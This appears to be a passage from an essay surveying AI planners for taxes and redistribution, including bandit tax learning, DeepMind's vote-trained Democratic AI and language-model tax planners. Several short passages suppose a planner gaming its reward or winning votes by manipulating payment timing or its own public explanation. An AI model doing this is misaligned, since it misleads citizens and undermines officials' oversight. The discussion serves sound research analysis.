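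Human officials can use a dashboard because they can postpone this choice until they see the options, and then argue about it. In its main appraisal manual, *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury tells officials to do roughly that. They price costs and benefits where they can, including WELLBYs where appropriate, and then set out the total in a table beside the risks, the effects on different groups and the benefits they cannot price. The Treasury writes that "a single summary metric of social value is not enough" to judge value for money.

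For a benefit without a price, officials can ask how much it would have to be worth. If a new park would lose £2 million on everything they can price, ministers need only decide whether its beauty is worth more than £2 million. The Treasury also lets officials give extra weight to money that goes to poorer households. The weight is

(national median income / group's median income)^1.3

so a pound for a group on half the national median counts as about £2.46, and a pound for a group on twice the median as about 41p. This resembles the income weights of the AI Economist, but officials must show the unweighted result as well, so ministers can see how much the weights matter.

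People can still rely on one number even when they have a dashboard. In *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, the Treasury lists a "continued over-emphasis" on benefit-cost ratios among the problems it set out to fix. The new manual tells officials not to reject a project just because its ratio is below a threshold. It also warns that a ratio can change easily. Suppose a road brings £100 million in benefits, costs £50 million to build and does £10 million of harm through emissions. If officials subtract the harm from the benefits, the ratio is 1.8. If they add it to the costs, the ratio is 1.67. The net benefit is £40 million either way, so a government rewarded for its ratio could improve its score by subtracting harms from benefits instead of adding them to costs.

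No major government has adopted happiness as its only objective, and official interest in the WELLBY remains uneven. A member of the World Wellbeing Panel, a group of researchers who answer questions about wellbeing policy, found no mention of it by the statistics offices of Australia, India, China, France, Germany or the United States. In June 2026, a UK MP asked whether the Treasury planned to update its 2021 wellbeing guidance. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, did not commit to an update. She said the new Green Book had reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing, and promised a meeting with a minister to discuss further improvements.

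## Learning taxes when welfare must be inferred from behaviour

A government that distrusts both composite indices and satisfaction surveys can instead infer welfare from what people do when a tax changes. Someone who still buys a product after a $3 tax is added presumably values it at least $3 above its untaxed price. *Adaptive Maximization of Social Welfare* (Cesa-Bianchi, Colomboni and Kasy, 2025) studies how fast a planner can learn the best tax from such evidence. Its results are theorems, apart from one small simulation.

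### Adding up demand

In the basic model, people arrive one at a time and each makes a single yes-or-no choice, such as whether to buy the taxed product. A person would pay a tax of up to v, a number between 0 and 1 that the planner never sees. If the tax x is no higher than v, the person buys, and social welfare from that person is

x + λ(v − x)

If x is higher than v, the person doesn't buy and welfare is zero. The first term is public revenue. The second is the person's private gain (the most they would have paid minus what they did pay) multiplied by a weight λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.7, a dollar of private gain counts as much as 70 cents of revenue.

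One purchase at a tax of 0.3 cannot show whether v was 0.31 or 0.9. But if the planner tries many rates on many people, it learns the share G(x) who buy at each rate, and that is enough to calculate average welfare:

U(x) = x × G(x) + λ × (area under the demand curve G to the right of x)

In an invented example, ten people face a tax in whole dollars, and the most each would pay is also a whole number of dollars.

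| Tax | Buyers | Revenue | Private gain | Welfare at λ = 0.7 | Welfare at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 0 | 8 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 18 | 12.6 | 9 |
| $1 | 8 | 8 | 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 | 15 | 13 |
| $2 | 6 | 12 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 14.8 | 14 |
| $3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| $4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

At a tax of $1, six of the eight buyers would also have paid $2, so each gains at least a dollar. Three of the six would have paid $3 and gain a second dollar, and one would have paid $4 and gains a third. The private gain is therefore 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, the sum of the number of buyers at each higher tax. The best tax is $1 if λ is 0.7 and $2 if λ is 0.5.

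### Why judging one tax means trying others

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use *regret* to measure the welfare lost while the planner learns. Regret is the total welfare the best fixed tax would have produced minus the total the planner's changing taxes produced. If a planner picks taxes at random and never learns, its regret grows in proportion to T, the number of people.

In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. The best methods keep regret to about √T after T choices. Rawat gives the example of a shop learning what price to charge, which loses about 100 customers' worth of revenue over 10,000 customers. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that no method of learning taxes can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T^(2/3), which is about 464 for 10,000 people, ignoring constant factors.

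The difference arises because the planner never observes the private gain. The next table shows two invented towns of 100 people, with λ = 0.5.

| Tax | Buyers in town A | Welfare in town A | Buyers in town B | Welfare in town B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 100 | 167 | 100 | 170 |
| $2 | 50 | 142 | 50 | 145 |
| $3 | 42 | 147 | 48 | 165 |
| $4 | 42 | 168 | 42 | 168 |

The best tax is $4 in town A and $1 in town B. But a planner that tries only these two taxes sees the same purchases in both towns, however long it continues. It has to try $3, which is never the best tax, to find out how much buyers gain when the tax is $1. A monopolist would not have this problem, because its profit at a given price depends only on sales at that price.

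The proof uses a similar pair of cases, in which two taxes differ in welfare by ε per person and the planner doesn't know which is better. To find out, it must try an intermediate tax on about 1/ε² people, with a substantial loss on each. If it doesn't experiment, it may lose ε on each of T people. The worst case is ε = T^(−1/3), where both losses are about T^(2/3). With a million people, ε is 0.01, and the planner loses on the order of 10,000 either way. In an ordinary bandit problem, trying the worse option loses only ε each time, so the total loss from 1/ε² trials is 1/ε, and the worst case is only √T.

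### A matching algorithm and its cost to citizens

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' algorithm, Tempered Exp3 for Social Welfare, comes within a small logarithmic factor of this limit. It works on an evenly spaced grid of taxes and repeats four steps for each person:

1. Choose a tax at random, strongly favouring those with high estimated welfare, but reserve a share γ of choices for taxes drawn evenly from the whole grid.
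2. See whether the person buys.
3. Update estimated demand, giving more weight to purchases at rarely tried taxes. A purchase at a tax that had a 5% chance of selection counts as 20.
4. Recalculate the welfare of every tax by adding up estimated demand at the higher ones, as in the first table.

The even draws in step 1 make the planner keep trying taxes that look bad. The standard bandit method, Exp3, needs fewer of them.

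The guarantee holds for any sequence of people, even if a recession hits halfway through, but it is loose. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues bound total regret for T people at about 6 × (log T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), or 0.14 per person for a million people and 0.03 for a hundred million. In their simulation, where people's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, picking taxes at random would lose only about 0.10 per person. The algorithm started at that level and cut its average regret by more than half.

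In the AI Economist, exploration used only computing time, but here real people pay the experimental taxes. With λ at 0.7 and a population of one million, the suggested settings give about 10,000 people (1%) a tax drawn uniformly from the whole grid, and some would face the highest tax on it. Regret is the sum of these losses, regardless of who bears them, so a low total can include large losses for a few people. Two people in the same position can also pay different taxes only because the planner needs information. Without experiments, though, a government may settle on the wrong tax and reduce welfare for everyone who comes afterwards.

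The theorems also assume that each person decides once and responds only to the current tax. If shoppers know that taxes vary at random, they may wait for a low one, much as Lucas's firms hurried to invest while a temporary tax credit lasted. Their refusal to buy today would then reflect their willingness to wait rather than how much they value the product. The benchmark is also a single fixed tax, which may be a poor choice if conditions change a lot.

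### Faster learning when welfare has a single peak

Regret can fall to about √T if people's values come from the same distribution throughout and average welfare is concave in the tax. Concavity means that each further increase in the tax adds less welfare than the one before, or takes more away. Welfare then has a single peak and no dips, so a tax between two candidates is never worse than the worse of the two, and trying it loses little welfare.

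For this case, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use a search that keeps an interval very likely to contain the best tax. The search compares three taxes inside the interval, also sampling the taxes between them, and cuts off one end when the evidence shows that the best tax is not there. For a million people, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

The ten people in the first table meet the second condition, at least for whole-dollar taxes, but the two towns do not. Half of each town would pay only $1 and most of the rest would pay $4, so a tax between those amounts drives away many buyers without collecting much more from those who remain. A government would have to rule out such a split before seeing the demand that could reveal it.

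### What replaces the hand-made index

When welfare is inferred from behaviour, designers don't have to list its components. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give the example of a government that sets unemployment benefit and rewards its planner for employment. That planner might earn the most reward by making unemployed people as miserable as possible. The inferred measure counts lower benefits as a loss to the people who receive them. It also takes in reasons that designers never thought to list. If a parent turns down a job to be at home with a child, the planner can infer that the time is worth more to them than the after-tax pay.

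The designers still choose the weights, even in an extension to income tax that lets the weight on private gain vary with a person's potential wage, usually so that low earners count for more. People in this version choose only whether to work, not how many hours. The algorithm's upper bound on regret grows with the cube root of the number of tax brackets, so the bound for seven brackets, as in the AI Economist, is about 1.9 times the bound for one. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) proves that a program can learn a policymaker's welfare function from a manageable number of noisy judgments about past policies. That would supply the weights, but they would copy the policymaker's priorities, whatever those were.

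The welfare formula holds for choices much more complicated than whether to buy, but only if there are no income effects or externalities. Income effects occur when having more money changes what people choose. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) show that in job-search models with income effects, a basic income could raise or lower employment, and could lead workers to trade pay for better conditions. A planner that looked only at jobs and earnings could count that improvement as a loss. Externalities are effects on other people, such as traffic jams, which a driver's own choices do not reveal. *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) gives a separate guarantee for congestion taxes. Its method finds nearly optimal taxes in a number of rounds that grows with the square of the number of roads, provided that drivers settle into a stable pattern after each tax change.

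### Addiction, misinformation and poverty

Everything above assumes that people's choices reveal what is good for them, an assumption that is harder to make for gambling. In a field experiment reported in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2025), frequent bettors expected on average to break even but lost 7.5 cents of every dollar they bet. Suppose a bettor who expects to break even on a $100 bet enjoys it enough to pay a tax of up to $10. The average loss of $7.50 reduces the bet's actual value to $2.50. At a tax of $4, the formula gives a private gain of $6, although the bettor ends up $1.50 worse off. If the tax rises to $11 and the bettor stops, the bettor avoids that $1.50 loss, but the formula treats the change as a loss of $6.

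Brown and colleagues also found self-control problems, which were significant but smaller than the overoptimism. Some bettors want to cut down and struggle to do so, according to Stanford IFDM, a research initiative on financial decisions. Compulsion badly distorts the measure because an addict keeps betting as the tax rises, and the formula counts such steady demand as great enjoyment. If the planner also controlled advertising, it could encourage false hopes of winning, which would raise measured welfare while bettors lost more (a Goodhart effect).

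Misinformation can also make people undervalue something. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues list copays, the part of a medical bill that an insured patient pays, among the policies a government might tune. In *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing*, Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer (2024) studied 65-year-olds in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Patients' birth months affected how much they could spend on drugs before their own costs jumped. A $100 cut in this monthly budget raised mortality by 13.9%.

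An earlier version of the study, *The Health Costs of Cost-Sharing* (2021), found that high-risk patients, such as those most likely to have a heart attack, cut back most on the drugs that would help them most. In a survey, only a third of 65-year-olds thought that missing their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences. A planner that inferred welfare from these choices would conclude that the patients valued the drugs little, and could set copays so high that people die.

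Poor people may know what a product is worth and still be unable to buy it. Berkouwer and Dean (2022), in *Credit, Attention, and Externalities in the Adoption of Energy Efficient Technologies*, offered an efficient charcoal stove to 1,000 households in Nairobi. The stove saved $237 in fuel over two years, but households would pay only $12 for it. Drawing their attention to the savings made no difference, whereas a loan more than doubled what they would pay. A welfare weight would have to be about 20 to make up the difference between $12 and $237, but Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' theorems only cover weights up to 1.

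Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues suggest using their algorithm to find the best subsidy for mosquito nets, building on an experiment in Kenyan prenatal clinics. In that experiment, reported in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (Cohen and Dupas, 2010), uptake fell by 60 percentage points when the price of a net rose from zero to 60 cents. The formula would therefore value a net at less than 60 cents for 60 of every 100 women. But the women who paid more were no sicker than average, and those who got free nets were no less likely to use them, so the price did not direct nets to the women who needed them most. They propose adding a term for the protection a net gives to other people, but the formula would still undervalue protecting a woman who has no money.

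Designers could correct each of these errors, for instance by subtracting bettors' unexpected losses or adding the life-years that a drug saves. But they would need outside evidence about what is good for people, and they would have to choose which corrections to make, so parts of the measure would again be designed by hand. The measure is most trustworthy when people buy familiar things that they can afford and understand.

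### Sharing out resources under other welfare functions

A planner can learn faster if it observes how much people benefit. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) considers a fixed population and a limited number of identical resources in each round, such as tutoring slots in a school district. The planner sets each person's chance of getting a slot, then observes the benefit only for those who got one. It chooses the chances that would maximise welfare if everyone's benefit were at the top of its plausible range. This favours people it knows little about, and the ranges narrow as results come in.

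The welfare function must never fall when someone gains, must be concave, and must not change too sharply when one person's benefit changes slightly. Regret then grows as about n + √(nkT) over T rounds, and no method can do much better. The guarantee covers the plain mean, the minimum, and rank-based weights, which include the AI Economist's equality times productivity after rescaling. If a single weekly slot is worth 8 points to one pupil and 4 to another, a planner that maximises the mean always gives it to the first pupil. One that maximises the minimum gives the first pupil a one-third chance and the second a two-thirds chance, so both expect 2.67 points. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that real benefits may be hard to elicit, unstable or disputed.

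Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization*, assume even more information. Items arrive one at a time, like donations to a food bank, and the planner knows what each is worth to everyone before giving it away. If the mix of items stays the same, the planner can give each one where it raises welfare most, and the average regret per item shrinks roughly as 1/T. If the mix changes in arbitrary ways, no method can bring average regret to zero without further data, but a record of one comparable past period, such as last week's donations, restores the 1/T rate. The guarantee covers a family of welfare functions from near the plain mean towards the minimum, but not the minimum itself.

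The choice of welfare function can also make learning much slower. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) studies a planner whose every action affects N people and whose goal is to maximise the geometric mean of their expected benefits. This mean changes sharply when anyone's expected benefit is close to zero, so small errors in estimating the worst-off person's benefit matter a great deal. Over T rounds, regret grows as T^((N−1)/N), which for ten people is T^0.9. Ignoring constants, that averages about 0.25 a round over a million rounds, compared with 0.001 if regret grew as √T. The paper also proves that no algorithm can guarantee that average regret shrinks if benefits can change arbitrarily from round to round and the planner sees only the results of its own actions.

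## A redistribution rule trained on people's votes

A government can let people try two policies and vote for the one they prefer, instead of inferring their welfare from what they buy. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, trained a planner this way in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). They rewarded it for the votes that its rule for sharing out money won against a rival rule. Players also voted in the simulated New York, but those votes were not part of the planner's reward.

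### An investment game with unequal players

Four people play ten rounds for real money. In every round one of them, the head player, receives 10 coins. The other three, the tail players, each receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides all of it among the four.

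The team wrote three rules by hand as baselines. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share. The libertarian rule returns each player's contribution plus 60%. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their coins each player gave. In this invented round, the players contribute 11 coins, which grow to 17.6.

| Player | Coins received | Coins given | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
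|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 10 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Tail 1 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Tail 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Tail 3 | 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules have drawbacks. Under strict egalitarianism, a player who gives a coin gets only 0.4 coins back, so a player earns more by giving nothing and sharing in what the others contribute. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions under this rule fell from round to round. The libertarian rule encourages everyone to give but preserves the initial inequality.

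Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player may have no reason to give. If all four players in the example gave everything, each would get 8.8 coins, but the head player could have kept 10. When the others give everything, the head player earns more by giving everything than by giving nothing only if each tail player starts with more than 5 coins. Real head players did contribute less when the others were poorer.

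### Training on simulated voters

Training the planner directly on people would have been too slow and expensive, so the team recorded more than 4,000 people playing under various rules. They then trained neural networks, called virtual players, to predict a person's next contribution from the game so far.

The virtual players vote by a formula. In the pilot games, people's votes depended most on how much they were paid relative to the coins they had started with. The chance that a virtual player prefers rule A to rule B is therefore

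1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d))

where d is the player's total payout over ten rounds under A, minus the total under B, divided by the coins the player receives per round.

The planner is another neural network. It takes as input what each player received and gave in the current round, and outputs how to divide the fund. In 10,000 updates, each based on about 2,000 simulated votes, it learned to win more votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament among hand-written rules. The team then tested the learned rule with new people and used the results to improve the virtual players and retrain the planner.

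The voting formula contains a welfare function that nobody chose on moral grounds. A tail player on 4 coins who earns 4 more over the whole game has a d of 1 and an 80% chance of voting for the new rule. The head player would need 10 extra coins to be equally likely to switch. In a close contest, an extra coin for the tail player therefore counts 2.5 times as much as one for the head player. This weighting resembles the inverse-income weights in the AI Economist.

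Large gains and losses affect votes much less than their size suggests. Doubling the tail player's gain to 8 coins raises the probability of winning their vote only from 80% to 94%. If a player starts out undecided, taking everything from them loses the planner at most half a vote. A rule that gave each tail player a d of 1 and left the head player with nothing could average 2.4 of the four votes.

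The formula also ignores the coins that players keep. Someone who keeps 4 coins is as rich as someone who invests 4 and gets 4 back, but only the second outcome makes a virtual player more likely to vote for the rule. This flaw is probably minor here, because every coin invested becomes 1.6 for the group.

### How the learned rule fared with real voters

In the main experiment, 3,284 people recruited online in the UK and the US played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under one of the baselines. (The article's figure of 2,508 excludes those who compared the learned rule with strict egalitarianism.) Participants then voted between the two rules they had tried and played four more rounds under one of them. Each rule's chance of selection equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

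The study's preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), gives the learned rule's share of the vote for each distribution of coins.

| Coins per round | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% |
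| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% |
| All groups | 66% | 61% | 54% |

The learned rule won overall against each baseline, but only narrowly against the liberal egalitarian one. Koster and colleagues report no reliable difference between those two in the two most unequal conditions taken together. But they tested only whether the learned rule was more popular, and its 44% of the vote in the most unequal groups looks more like a defeat than a tie. The virtual players had predicted 51% there, and 52% in the equal groups, where the real figure was 65%. The simulated votes were therefore an imperfect proxy for real votes, which may themselves be a poor proxy for welfare.

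Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule pays people according to the fraction of their coins they give. The main difference is that the learned rule returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half. Koster and colleagues conclude that people facing this kind of dilemma prefer rules that punish free riders.

In the game, everyone can afford to give half, and the planner knows what each person received. A real government would find it harder to tell a free rider from someone who is ill or caring for a parent. The AI Economist's planner had a similar difficulty, because it could not observe skill. A rule that withholds payment from low contributors could therefore punish people for bad luck, and healthy voters might still support it.

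The learned rule also beat human referees. The team trained 61 earlier participants as referees for up to an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In games where the tail players received 4 coins, 62% of voters preferred the learned rule. The human referees had rewarded tail players too little for giving generously from their few coins. But the referees had practised on only a few games, compared with the planner's millions of simulated votes.

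*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to choose a rival rule for training. People play two games under the same rule and vote for the one they preferred. The games differ only in how the players happened to behave, but the votes still indicate which outcomes people like. The planner trains against copies of itself, and the researchers then collect new data under the improved rule. After seven cycles and 1,656 participants, the planner won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

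The repeated cycles were useful because people changed their behaviour as the rule changed. Models trained on early games became steadily worse at predicting later ones, which is consistent with the Lucas critique. But collecting new data exposes real people to unfinished rules. Balaguer and colleagues say their method is suitable only where such experiments are safe, and suggest starting from a rule trained in simulation.

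### Majorities and the people they outvote

The strongest evidence on majority rule comes from a second planner, which Koster and colleagues trained with simulated players who sought only to maximise their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, it learned to pay the three tail players, who held three of the four votes, and neglect the head player. Real head players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Of 736 people who tried both learned rules, 57% preferred the one trained on imitations of human players.

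Money, rather than the vote, protected the head player. In the most unequal groups this player received 10 of the 16 coins, so the majority needed their cooperation to prosper. A poor minority would have little to withhold. The voting formula would make its votes easy to win, but the planner would lose little by ignoring them.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could lead to a "tyranny of the majority", but argue that the problem is less severe in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they do in real income distributions. This is a fair answer for a dispute between one rich person and three poorer ones, but they tested no group in which the poor were a minority. They also suggest changing the planner's objective to protect minorities, much as laws do. That could work, but someone other than the majority would have to decide which protections to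 include.

They also stress that the results do not support "AI government". They want people to use the method to design policies that elected representatives can then adopt or reject. In an announcement from the University of Exeter (2022), Oliver Hauser, one of the researchers, says that learning from votes keeps humans "in the loop". This is true of training, but the finished rule divides the money without human input, so the safeguard depends on officials being willing to reject or replace it.

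In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object more sharply to calling the method democratic. They describe the method as "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning", and argue that democracy also needs leadership, organised groups and public debate. Debate can change what people want, whereas the planner takes their preferences as given. The participants never discussed the rules with one another, so the votes cannot show which rule they would have chosen after hearing the head player's case.

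In the later review *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) accept that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy. They hope language models will help people reach agreement by deliberating as well as voting.

### What a vote can miss

Votes in the game mostly reflected self-interest. After voting, participants said which rule would be fairer, which would help the majority, and which would make them better off. The last answer was by far the best predictor of their vote, although most of the other answers also helped predict it. A vote share therefore largely measures how many people expect to gain, though it also reflects some concern for fairness.

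Voters also judged each rule after only ten rounds, which favours rules that bring benefits quickly. A government that holds a vote soon after changing a policy would face the same problem. A tax that pays for schools might lose such a vote even if most voters would eventually support it.

This planner had few ways to win votes without making anyone better off. It had to hand out the whole fund every round, so it could not save money for a giveaway just before the vote. The researchers also gave it no memory, mainly to keep its rule simple enough to describe, so it could not track individual players. A more capable planner, such as one that controlled the timing of payments or wrote the public explanation of its own policy, would have more ways to win votes without helping anyone.

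Voters can also try to exploit the planner. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their behaviour will be used for training may act strategically to influence the final rule. The lottery after the vote discourages dishonest voting between two finished rules, but does not prevent this manipulation.

### Rewarding total earnings instead

Several of the same researchers later rewarded a planner for the total resources that players kept over a whole game, instead of for votes (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*). The planner hands out resources from a common pool of 200 units to four players, who can keep or return any part of their share. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200, and once it is empty it cannot recover.

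In this game, a vote held too early could favour the wrong policy. If the players together keep two sevenths of a full pool each round, about 57 units, the rest grows back to 200. If they keep everything, they get 200 units once and nothing afterwards. Players who empty the pool are still ahead after three rounds, by 200 units to 171, but they fall behind in the fourth. Over 40 rounds, the players who let it regrow collect about 2,286.

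In the first experiment, 160 groups played 40 rounds under the learned planner or one of three baselines. An equal split encouraged free riding, and only 5% of those games lasted to the end. Sharing in proportion to what players had last returned kept 60% of games going, but never with all four players active. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, and so had nothing to return after that.

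Players gained about 150% more in total under the learned planner than under the proportional rule, with less inequality. The planner shared resources more equally when the pool was full. When resources were scarce, it cut off players who returned little. The cutoff usually lasted one to five rounds, and then the planner made them a generous offer. This gave them a way back into the game, which the proportional rule did not.

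The researchers used these observations to write a simpler rule that people could understand. It mixes equal and proportional sharing, with the weight on equal sharing set at

(pool / 200)^22

The weight is 1 when the pool is full but falls to 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180, so the rule is almost purely proportional unless the pool is nearly full. In the second experiment, the rule produced about as much as the learned planner and distributed it more equally.

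The team retrained the planner on the new data. In the third experiment, with 80 groups under each policy, the retrained planner produced more in total than the simple rule, but players rated the simple rule higher. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. A planner rewarded for votes might therefore have learned a different policy from one rewarded for earnings.

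These ratings are hard to compare because the researchers explained the two policies differently. Players under the simple rule read a description of how it would respond to the size of the pool, while those under the learned planner were told only that it aimed to earn everyone as much money as possible. Each group also rated only the policy it had played under, whereas voters in the earlier study had tried both. The simple rule may have been more popular because it shared more equally, because people knew what to expect, or both.

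In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner but fell under the proportional rule. This supports the worry about early votes, because people who voted after one game would have missed part of the planner's advantage.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to networks in which each person also serves as a local pool for their neighbours. The planner has to sustain cooperation in many overlapping groups, and a policy that suits one group may harm another.

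### Voting on the planner's objective

People could also vote on what the planner should try to achieve and let it work out how. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), including Stephan Zheng, who led the AI Economist, propose this as a research programme in *Social Environment Design Should be Further Developed for AI-based Policy-Making*. In their framework, citizens report their preferences, a voting procedure turns these into a social welfare function, and the planner changes the rules of the economy to maximise it. Citizens live under the new rules for a while and then vote again. The designers can limit how much the planner changes the rules in each round.

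Zhang and colleagues contrast this with Democratic AI, where people vote on the rules themselves and the majority's preference is the goal. Their framework allows other voting procedures, which might protect minorities better. Voters would also only need to say what they want from a complicated tax schedule, without having to forecast its effects.

Their example is a game in which citizens pick apples and the planner sets tax rates for three brackets. If citizens strip an area bare, its apples never grow back. The planner's objective is

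η × (total apples) + (1 − η) × (apples of the worst-off citizen)

where η is between 0 and 1. At η = 0.5 the two goals seem to have equal weight, but the total includes the worst-off citizen's apples too. An apple for that citizen adds 1 to the score, and an apple for anyone else adds 0.5. The planner would therefore take an apple from the poorest citizen if this gave three more to the richest. Citizens who voted for an even balance might be surprised by the result.

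In the example, η is the citizens' average selfishness, or how much they care about their own apples compared with their neighbours'. This is an odd substitute for a vote, because a selfish citizen who expects to be the poorest would want a low η. If citizens reported their preferred η instead, they could gain by exaggerating under an average. Suppose two citizens report 0.8 and 0.9 and a third wants 0.5. If the third reports honestly, the average is 0.73, but reporting 0 lowers it to 0.57, much closer to 0.5. Using the median would remove this incentive. Zhang and colleagues leave untruthful reports to future research, and they released code for the game without experimental results.

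Letting citizens vote on objectives is better than leaving the weights to the designers, and repeated votes would let citizens change their minds after seeing the results. But voting cannot make up for a component that every welfare function on offer leaves out, just as trying many weights for the pandemic index cannot make up for a component missing from the index.

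## Language models as tax planners and as simulated citizens

Koster and colleagues could test their redistribution rule on thousands of real people because it only had to divide a small fund. Nobody can test a national tax system that way, so most researchers who followed the AI Economist have tried to make the simulation more realistic. Some built larger simulated economies and kept training neural networks. Others used large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue a given text, as planners and citizens.

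### Larger economies with trained networks

*TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulates an economy of up to 10,000 households whose starting wealth is based on an American survey. Each household chooses how much to save and how long to work, and the government sets its spending and the taxes on income and wealth. The researchers reward the government for growth in GDP (total output), low inequality, social welfare or a mixture of these.

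One of their learning methods raised GDP but lowered welfare. Households worked more and consumed less, and their savings paid for equipment that increased output. But in this model, working more and consuming less both lower a household's utility. When the researchers tested the trained policy, yearly utility averaged 8.7 for the richest tenth of households and about −26 for the poorer half.

The GDP reward is also flawed regardless of how people feel about work, because it adds up yearly growth rates, so a slump and a recovery can score higher than stability. If GDP falls from 100 to 50 and then returns to 100, the growth rates of −50% and +100% add up to +50% before discounting, while constant GDP scores zero. Mi and colleagues report no planner that exploited this. Rewarding changes in the logarithm of GDP would remove the incentive, because the fall and the recovery would cancel out.

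*ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) adapted this economy and rewarded the government with the sum of household utilities (the logarithm of consumption minus a cost of work). The households observe the current tax settings, so one trained network can respond to many tax systems without retraining. Under the learned taxes, households worked less, earned higher wages and consumed more, but saved less. These results were compared only with an economy that had no taxes, which is a weak baseline.

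In *EconGym*, Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025) divided the government into three authorities. The fiscal authority is rewarded for GDP growth, equality or welfare; the central bank for stable inflation and output; and the pension authority for keeping the pension fund solvent. A trained network, a language model or a fixed rule can run each authority. The table shows four of the combinations the researchers tried.

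| Government | Years before breakdown | GDP (billions) | Labour | Welfare (thousands) | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank only, fixed rule | 73 | 23.2 | 1,054 | 1,260 | 0.37 |
| Language models in all three roles | 7 | 2.0 | 744 | 84 | 0.68 |
| Trained networks in all three roles | 5 | 1.5 | 1,020 | −89 | 0.37 |
| Saez taxes, trained pension authority, language-model central bank | 78 | 30.6 | 1,355 | 1,170 | 0.32 |

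GDP and welfare appear to be totals over the whole run, so the governments that broke down early score low partly for that reason. The researchers conclude that combinations of AI and economic rules do best. The combination in the last row has the highest GDP and the lowest inequality, but its welfare is 7% lower than that of the single fixed rule in the first row, possibly because its citizens supplied 29% more labour.

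### A planner that learns from its prompt

*LLM Economist* uses a language model for every role. In the main experiments, 100 workers and a tax planner all ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The researchers drew each worker's skill from a curve fitted to incomes in a 2023 census survey, and a worker's income is skill multiplied by hours worked. A language model also wrote personas based on census statistics, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success and a 45-year-old teacher who considers taxes a civic duty. The researchers sampled traits such as age and occupation separately, so the links between them are only approximate. The simulated New York's Bayesian network captured these links better.

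At each step, the worker's prompt contains their income, taxes and recent history, and the model replies with weekly working hours from 0 to 100. The prompt can also include a hint calculated from past results, such as that cutting hours lowered utility, so the worker should increase them. The workers' responses to tax therefore come partly from a numerical search that the designers built in, and only partly from the model's idea of how an entrepreneur or a teacher behaves.

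The planner's prompt lists the distribution of incomes and utilities, recent welfare figures and the best tax schedule so far. The model replies with a change of up to 20 percentage points in each bracket's rate. The workers then adapt for a tax year, the program calculates welfare, and the result goes into the planner's next prompt. This method, called in-context reinforcement learning, leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas Q-learning corrects a table and the AI Economist adjusts a neural network. The model's only record of earlier attempts is the text in its prompt.

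The planner's performance depends heavily on the wording of its prompt. It reached 84.9% of the best achievable welfare when the prompt told it both to explore new tax rates and to settle on good ones. It reached 77.9% without the instruction to explore and 63.0% without the instruction to settle.

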